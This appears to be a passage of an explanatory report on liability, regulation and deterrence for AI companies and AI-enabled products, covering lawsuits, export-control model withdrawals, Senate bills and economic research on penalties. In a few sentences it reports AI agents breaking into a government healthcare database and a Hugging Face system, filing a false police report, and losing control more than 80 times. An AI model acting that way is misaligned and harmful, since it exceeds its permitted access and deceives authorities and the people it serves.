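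Much of their evidence is the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also lists incidents in 2026, such as AI agents gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police.

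The nonprofits must first show that they can sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use this law only if they have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general. The nonprofits say that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, which may make the requirement easier to meet.

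The bigger problem is the order they seek, which would require a judge to halt the work of five companies, mainly to prevent harms that have not happened, while competitors elsewhere carried on. An executive's alarming estimate that AI may go badly does not show that any particular practice is illegal today. Bonta has a better chance of getting some kind of order because he can connect specific testing failures to a specific attack.

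The companies may not be legally free to agree among themselves to slow AI development. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, reports a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to do so. A court order or statute requiring a slowdown would protect them from that accusation, which may be one reason some executives ask for government limits.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

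The federal government got two models withdrawn much faster than any of these plaintiffs could. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Associated Press described the order more narrowly, as a direction to block users abroad from the models for national security reasons (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The accounts may be compatible, because a company that can't reliably tell where its users are may have to switch a model off for everyone.

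Export controls let the department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go to foreigners. The government could issue the order quickly because it didn't need to prove its case to a judge first. It did not have to prove that the models were defective, that they had hurt anyone or that Anthropic had lied about them. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual right to challenge an agency in court.

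The order is not a liability tool, because it compensated nobody and did not establish that Anthropic had done anything wrong. Export controls govern who gets the technology, so they would do little about a chatbot that harms American teenagers. The department could also lift the order without publishing a finding that the models had become safer, which leaves other developers with little idea of what to avoid.

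Lawfare calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the administration's executive order on testing models disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI, for example, limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Under an open licensing system, companies would at least know what they had to show, as they do under California's permit system for driverless cars.

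Italy used data-protection law in a similar way in 2023, when its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy notices and an age check. Unlike the Commerce Department, the regulator published its reasons and the conditions for lifting its order.

### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would replace this patchwork with rules written for AI.

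| Proposal | Who could be liable, and for what | Proof of fault | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | AI companies, in civil suits, for harm their systems cause | Product-liability rules | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Companies, criminally, for chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or push them towards suicide, self-harm or violence | Knowing or reckless | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee on 30 April 2026 |
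| Senators' push on rogue AI | Makers and users of advanced models, in civil and criminal cases, for misuse | Not settled | Called for in September 2026 |
| Uthmeier's proposal for Florida | Companies, criminally, for crimes their chatbots engage in | Not settled | Proposed in September 2026 |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* quotes Hawley's comparison with a defective toy car that injures a child. The bill would settle nationwide whether AI systems are products, a question Conway answered for one app. But a successful plaintiff would still mainly win money, as in other injury suits.

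The GUARD Act, which Hawley wrote with Senator Richard Blumenthal, does more to remove products. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors, even if the companion had harmed no one. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously. Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved* explains that the new crimes cover companies that act knowingly or recklessly. Prosecutors would therefore not have to show that anyone wanted a child to be hurt, which is the proof that Florida's aiding theory lacks. As introduced, the bill capped the fine at $100,000 per offence, a trivial sum for a large AI company unless prosecutors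 could charge many offences.

The September proposal came after the Hugging Face break-in. Several senators from both parties argued that civil and criminal liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The proposal covers users as well as makers, so it would apply to a customer who lets an agent run without supervision.

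Congress had still not regulated the technology by mid-November. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that insiders saw only one bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting it, and Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but Durbin will have retired by then.

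### Strict criminal liability for developers

Some lawyers want to go further than the GUARD Act and convict developers without proof of recklessness or intent. Krook proposes strict-liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. He argues that autonomous AI leaves a "responsibility gap" because the model has no legal personality and so can't be guilty, the user may not have foreseen what it would do, and the developer can claim the same. He is especially worried about agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime, because those people may not know what they are contributing to.

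Developers are well placed to bear this risk because they choose how to train, test and monitor a model, which the public cannot do. In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court gave much the same reason for the strict device and drug offences. Damages may also be inadequate for the worst cases. The nonprofits' complaint points out that Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If a company could not pay for the damage it caused, the threat of damages would give it little reason to take enough care.

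The main objection is that strict liability would punish careful developers along with careless ones. A chatbot with a billion users will give some terrible answers however well its maker tests it, so a conviction for one of them would not show that the maker was careless. Companies could respond by making their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide or violence at all, which might turn away people who need help. They might also search less hard for incidents. If every loss of control were a crime, OpenAI would have incriminated itself by admitting to more than 80, and the next company would disclose less.

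American free-speech law is another obstacle. In *Smith v. California* (1959) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. The Court reasoned that sellers would stock only books they had inspected. If courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech, a strict-liability offence for harmful output could fail for the same reason. The GUARD Act is less vulnerable to this challenge because it requires knowledge or recklessness. An offence covering hacking by AI agents would also be less vulnerable, since breaking into a computer is conduct rather than speech.

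The objections are weaker if the offence is skipping a precaution rather than causing harm. The device offence works this way, and a maker can avoid it by checking its paperwork. A comparable rule could make it an offence to test a hacking-capable model without a required level of isolation, or to withhold an incident report. Companies that took all reasonable precautions could have a defence, as in Britain's law on self-driving cars. Representative Ro Khanna's proposal to certify new models, which Gold describes, could supply such a rule, because it would be easy to prove that a developer had released an uncertified model, whatever it intended.

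## How strongly each tool deters

Suits, recalls and prosecutions usually begin after a product has failed. They can still prevent later harm if the next maker expects the same consequences for a similar fault and fixes it before launch.

### What a maker expects to pay

In the standard model, a maker takes a precaution if it costs less than the penalty the maker expects without it. The expected penalty is the chance of paying multiplied by the amount, with a discount for delay because money due in several years costs less than money due today:

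expected penalty = chance of paying × amount ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years of delay

In a hypothetical case, a carmaker knows that a software fault will cause $100 million of harm and that a fix would cost $30 million. Many victims will not realise that the software was to blame, so the carmaker estimates only a 20 percent chance that it will have to pay for the harm. It would pay six years later, and it discounts future money at 10 percent a year. Its expected penalty is therefore 0.2 × $100 million ÷ 1.1⁶, or about $11 million. The carmaker saves money by leaving the fault in place, although the fix would prevent far more harm than it costs.

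Damages larger than the harm can make up for the cases in which the maker escapes. If the maker pays only one time in five, a court can multiply the damages by five. The expected penalty then rises to about $56 million, so the maker pays for the fix. It is still below $100 million because of the delay in payment, which a court could offset by adding interest from the date of the injury.

Punitive damages can serve as this multiplier, so a limit on them may affect whether a company makes the fix. In the invented example, the one-to-one limit that Tesla seeks in *Benavides* would be too low, while punitive damages of three times compensation, the usual maximum in Florida, would be enough.

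| Damages in the invented example | Expected penalty | Does the maker pay for the $30m fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation only ($100m) | $11.3m | No |
| Compensation plus an equal punitive award ($200m) | $22.6m | No |
| Compensation plus three times as much ($400m) | $45.2m | Yes |
| Five times the harm ($500m) | $56.4m | Yes |
| Five times the harm, but the maker has only $50m | $5.6m | No |

A multiplier can also be too large. If the maker's real chance of having to pay were 50 percent and the jury still multiplied damages by five, the expected penalty would be about $141 million. The maker might then spend more on precautions than the harm they prevent, or withdraw a useful product. Juries rarely know the true chance that a maker will have to pay. Large punitive awards are easier to justify against a maker that hid its fault, because hiding it lowered that chance.

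A fast penalty can deter without a multiplier. If a regulator could suspend the same maker's permit within a month, and the suspension would cost the maker $60 million, the fix would be worthwhile once the chance of suspension exceeded about 50 percent.

### Poor firms, insurance and prison

The last row of the table describes a firm that can't pay the full damages. A start-up with $50 million can lose no more than that, however large the verdict, so multiplying damages beyond that amount adds no deterrence. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. The problem is worst for a small company whose product could hurt many people at once.

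If the maker has liability insurance, the deterrent effect depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the insurer covers the whole loss and charges the same premium with or without the fix, the maker gains nothing by spending the $30 million. If the insurer can inspect the software and lower the premium by the expected payout when the maker makes the fix, the maker faces the same $11 million as before. Insurers can do this more easily for sprinklers in a factory than for a model whose failures its own developer can't predict. Some states, including California, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so the maker would have to pay those itself.

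An executive who risks prison makes a separate calculation. Suppose delaying the launch would cost the executive a $1 million bonus, and launching with the fault carries a 5 percent chance of prison. The executive has a reason to delay if staying out of prison is worth more than $20 million to them. Many people would value their freedom that highly. But if the chance is only 0.5 percent, the figure rises to $200 million, and the threat deters much less.

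Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the main theoretical argument for prison in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985). He argued that the fine needed to deter someone rises with their gain from the offence and their chance of avoiding punishment, and may exceed everything they own. Prison then adds a threat that fines cannot. Because fines cost society less than prison, courts should use them as fully as possible and add prison only where fines do not deter enough.

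This argument fits start-up founders well. It also seems to fit the people at a rich company who decide whether to launch a product. The company could pay any realistic fine, but these people have only a tiny fraction of its wealth, and a launch may cause far more harm than they could ever pay for. They may also have changed jobs by the time the company pays.

### Probability and severity

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. If Y is the gain, f the punishment, p the chance of conviction and U the satisfaction a person gets from a given sum, the offender's expected satisfaction is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Raising either p or f lowers this total, so both deter.

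Whether the size or the likelihood of a punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a 10 percent chance of a $200 million fine deters as much as a 20 percent chance of a $100 million fine. People who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment, and people who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker cited state data on seven serious crimes, including burglary and robbery, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those data are weak evidence about carmakers and software companies, which plan ahead with lawyers and accountants.

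Because catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous sums. But Becker pointed out that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A firm also cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. For product safety, a further problem is that this policy leaves most dangerous products on sale. An inspection or a recall investigation can get the fault fixed, so it may be worth its cost even if a large fine would deter just as well.

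### Liability or regulation

A lawsuit requires a manufacturer to pay after harm occurs, while a safety regulator sets requirements beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four points. Liability works better when the manufacturer knows more about the risks than the government does. It also costs less to run, because courts act only when somebody is hurt. Regulation works better when manufacturers could not pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a suit.

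These factors favour liability for some AI-enabled products and regulation for others. NHTSA let Tesla and Waymo write their own software fixes, partly because the companies know their code best, and that knowledge favours liability. But patients may never find out that an algorithm misled their surgeon, which favours regulation. A developer of general-purpose models knows its models well but could cause more harm than it could pay for, so neither approach alone is adequate. Shavell (1984) concluded in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, that using both is generally best. Regulators can set minimum standards where they know enough, and the threat of suits can push makers to deal with risks that regulators have missed.

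### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that injury suits against the makers of many common products do more harm than good. They weigh three benefits of liability (safer products, prices that reflect risk, and compensation for victims) against legal costs, which average more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. They credit liability only with what it adds, because customers already avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators already set safety rules, and insurance already covers many injuries.

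Some research has found little sign that civil liability adds much deterrence for makers of widely sold products. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose about ninefold between 1976 and 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster than before. One later study found that strict liability had made flying more dangerous, because sales of new planes fell and people flew older ones. Suits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine did not change.

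Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They objected that Polinsky and Shavell's case against liability relied too heavily on two unusual products, aircraft and vaccines. Aircraft buyers already care a great deal about crashes, and vaccine makers had few alternative designs. They also argued that the few existing studies used rough data that could easily hide a modest benefit. And they thought Polinsky and Shavell had applied a much lower standard to the evidence that markets and regulators make products safe.

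Both sides cite John Graham's research on cars. His statistical analysis of deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no detectable effect of liability. In five case studies, including one on the Pinto's fuel tank, he concluded that liability had never been necessary for a safety improvement, because reputation or regulation would eventually have produced it. But he also judged that liability had contributed to most of the improvements and sometimes made them come sooner. Polinsky and Shavell stress that liability was never necessary, while Goldberg and Zipursky stress its contribution. That contribution matters more for the people who would have been driving before the improvements otherwise arrived.

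Goldberg and Zipursky also argue persuasively that reputation and regulation would probably work less well without suits, because a suit can uncover a danger that then reaches newspapers and regulators. With the General Motors ignition switch, for example, experts in an injury suit discovered that the part had been quietly changed. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this effect but give it little weight.

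Part of the dispute is about fairness, and better statistics would not settle it. Polinsky and Shavell left fairness out of their calculation, as economists usually do. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that a person whose toaster catches fire because its maker neglected the risk should be able to hold the maker to account, even if the suit doesn't make later toasters safer.

The sceptics' own reasoning leaves a large role for liability over AI-enabled products. They accept that the case for suits is stronger when the victim is a stranger, because a company that injures a stranger does not lose a customer. Naibel Benavides Leon, for example, had never bought a Tesla. The sceptics also rely heavily on regulators to keep products safe, but no American agency can recall a general-purpose chatbot, and NHTSA has no performance standard for driver assistance. Their argument is strongest for AI-enabled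 medical devices, which the FDA reviews, although it clears most of them because they are similar to older devices.

### What happened to innovation and safety

The best evidence on how liability affects innovation comes from medical devices, and it shows that the effect depends on who has to pay. Carmakers and AI companies often warn that liability will stop them from inventing things.

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of an artificial jaw joint, went bankrupt after widespread failures. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Other suppliers saw that they might have to pay for implants they had not designed, and many stopped selling to any implant maker. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. It left out jaw and breast implants, where the failures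 themselves might have discouraged inventors. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and American firms fell behind even foreign implant makers, which could buy materials elsewhere. The paper valued the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, not counting any injuries avoided.

DuPont and the other suppliers kept inventing new materials, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not help design an implant from liability, and implant patents recovered four to five years later. The final version of the study, Galasso and Luo (2022), reports the same pattern.

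The same thing could happen in AI, and Galasso and Luo name both AI and robotics as fields at risk. For a company that sells access to a large model, customers building medical or legal tools may bring in little revenue and a lot of legal risk. If courts made the company pay the damages whenever a small customer went bankrupt, it might refuse to serve such customers. But a plastic supplier has little influence over how an implant works, while a model's developer shapes much of what the finished tool does. A blanket exemption like the 1998 law would therefore remove more deterrence in AI than it did in plastics.

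When patients sue the device maker itself, the damage to innovation is smaller and temporary. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; final version 2026) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During large groups of suits, which lasted about seven years on average, the sued firms were about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product in the product category under litigation. Their rivals in that category slowed less. Launches recovered soon after the suits ended, other categories were unaffected, and patenting did not slow.

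A simple comparison could mislead, because firms with troubled products may both attract suits and launch fewer products, so the researchers used two outside influences on the number of suits. From 1999 to 2019, an alternative FDA system kept some reports of problems in 100 device categories out of public view, and the number of suits varied with what the public could see. Suits also fell for devices with premarket approval after the Supreme Court protected their makers in *Riegel*. Launches fell during litigation in both analyses.

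Galasso and Luo also found that devices launched during and after the suits were linked to fewer deaths and injuries than earlier ones. This is the closest the research comes to directly measuring whether suits make later products safer. The slowdown may have deprived patients of some useful devices, but it may also have given firms time to correct their designs.

Some products could be safer overall and still attract more suits. The Cato Institute's 2012 review *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts may be biased against new kinds of risk. One example would be a driverless car that avoids many ordinary crashes but causes a few strange ones. If juries punish the manufacturer for the strange crashes and ignore the ones the car prevented, liability could delay a product that would save lives.

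Recalls can deter companies by lowering their share price as well as by making them pay for repairs. In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders of drug companies and carmakers lost much more than the direct cost of a recall. Other researchers re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little sign of such losses. Cheap software updates, which leave the product on the market, probably give investors even less reason to sell their shares.

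Publicity can also change companies' behavior without a verdict. Galasso and Luo report that, in their earlier research on CT scanner accidents, news coverage led the whole industry to innovate more, especially in features that limit radiation.

### Do penalties deter companies?

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest review of the evidence. It covers 265 studies of laws, inspections, fines and prosecutions, for offences ranging from pollution to price-fixing. It sorts the results into 40 categories and gives an average effect for the 19 with enough data. Punishment tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and in some categories offending went up. Deterrence appeared strongest in the weakest studies, such as those without control variables, which suggests that poor study design explains some of the apparent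 benefit.

Two years later, *What Works* (Schell-Busey and Simpson, 2016), by members of the same team, analysed 80 results from 58 studies. It found that regulatory policy, such as inspections, was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and that this effect was inconsistent. Combinations of approaches had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. It recommends regular inspections with an element of cooperation or education, backed by other measures.

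These findings count against relying on any one tool, including prison. Prosecutions are rare and the data are poor, so the findings don't show that prosecution fails. Agencies may also use several tools at once in the cases they care about most, so the benefit of combining tools may come partly from the extra attention those cases get. Very few of the studies could have covered anything like AI. The team planned an updated review in 2020, but that would also depend on what researchers have since measured.

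The chance of prison is easier to estimate. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2014.

- Prosecutors charged individuals at 104 of the companies, or 34 percent.
- They charged 414 people, mostly middle managers. Only 26 were chief executives.
- Of the 308 people convicted, 128 went to jail, for an average of 40 months.
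- About 15 percent of the cases against individuals ended in dismissal or acquittal, which Brandon Garrett, a law professor, calls far higher than usual for federal white-collar cases. Appeals courts reversed the convictions of nine more people.

Even when a company had admitted wrongdoing, prosecutors charged its chief executive in fewer than one case in ten. An executive considering an offence is even less likely to be charged, because these figures leave out companies that were never caught. This moves the executive in the invented example from the 5 percent case towards the 0.5 percent one.

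The figures are more than a decade old, and the Justice Department tightened its policy on individuals in September 2015. More recent evidence suggests weaker deterrence for companies, since *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) reported that federal penalties were falling. Garrett still opposes replacing cases against companies with cases against people. Only a company can pay a very large fine, compensate victims or change how it works. In cases against people, a company can also hand prosecutors a junior employee to protect its senior ones.

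### Software that changes every week

Implants, aircraft and vaccines stay the same for years, but Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update AI models almost weekly. At that pace, a maker would release about 300 versions during the six-year delay in the invented example.

The same basic calculation applies, but a software fix can be cheap and reach every user within days. If the fix in the example cost $5 million instead of $30 million, the maker would choose it over an expected penalty of $11 million. Small penalties may therefore be enough to make makers correct known faults. They will be less effective when the fix makes the product less attractive, as when a chatbot ends long conversations that users enjoy, because the maker then loses revenue every month.

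The maker of an unsafe AI product may be more or less likely to have to pay than the maker of an ordinary product. By the time a victim sues, the version that caused the harm may be gone. If so, experts can't take it apart as they did General Motors' ignition switches. But a chatbot's maker has records of what the chatbot told each user. In the Raines' case, OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of messages. Rules that require companies to keep old versions and logs would raise the chance of paying without raising any penalty.

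The 40 percent fall in device launches probably doesn't carry over to AI products. A device maker has to apply to the FDA, and lawyers often advise against redesigning a product during a suit because the change may look like an admission of fault. OpenAI and Character Technologies changed their chatbots while families were suing them, so that concern evidently didn't stop them. The finding that suits were followed by safer devices is also hard to apply to AI products, because a software update can remove a safety improvement as easily as add one.

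The supplier problem seems likely to carry over to AI products, because many small companies depend on a few large models. The advantage of combining tools seems likely to carry over too. Regular inspection matters even more for software, since a test before launch provides little information about a version released two months later. Garrett's findings on individuals depend on how companies divide up decisions, not on what they sell, so there is no obvious reason to expect more convictions at an AI company.

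Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify AI developers that meet a higher standard of care. In return, the developers would be protected from injury suits over customers' misuse of their models. He prefers to regulate the company and its safety practices because a rule written for one model soon goes out of date. Continuous checks would suit weekly updates better than a verdict that arrives six years late. But the protection would lower developers' expected penalty for customers' misuse to almost nothing, so safety would depend heavily on the certifiers, who would compete for the developers' business. Shavell concludes that liability and regulation work best together, which is a reason to keep some liability, at least for a developer that misleads its certifier.
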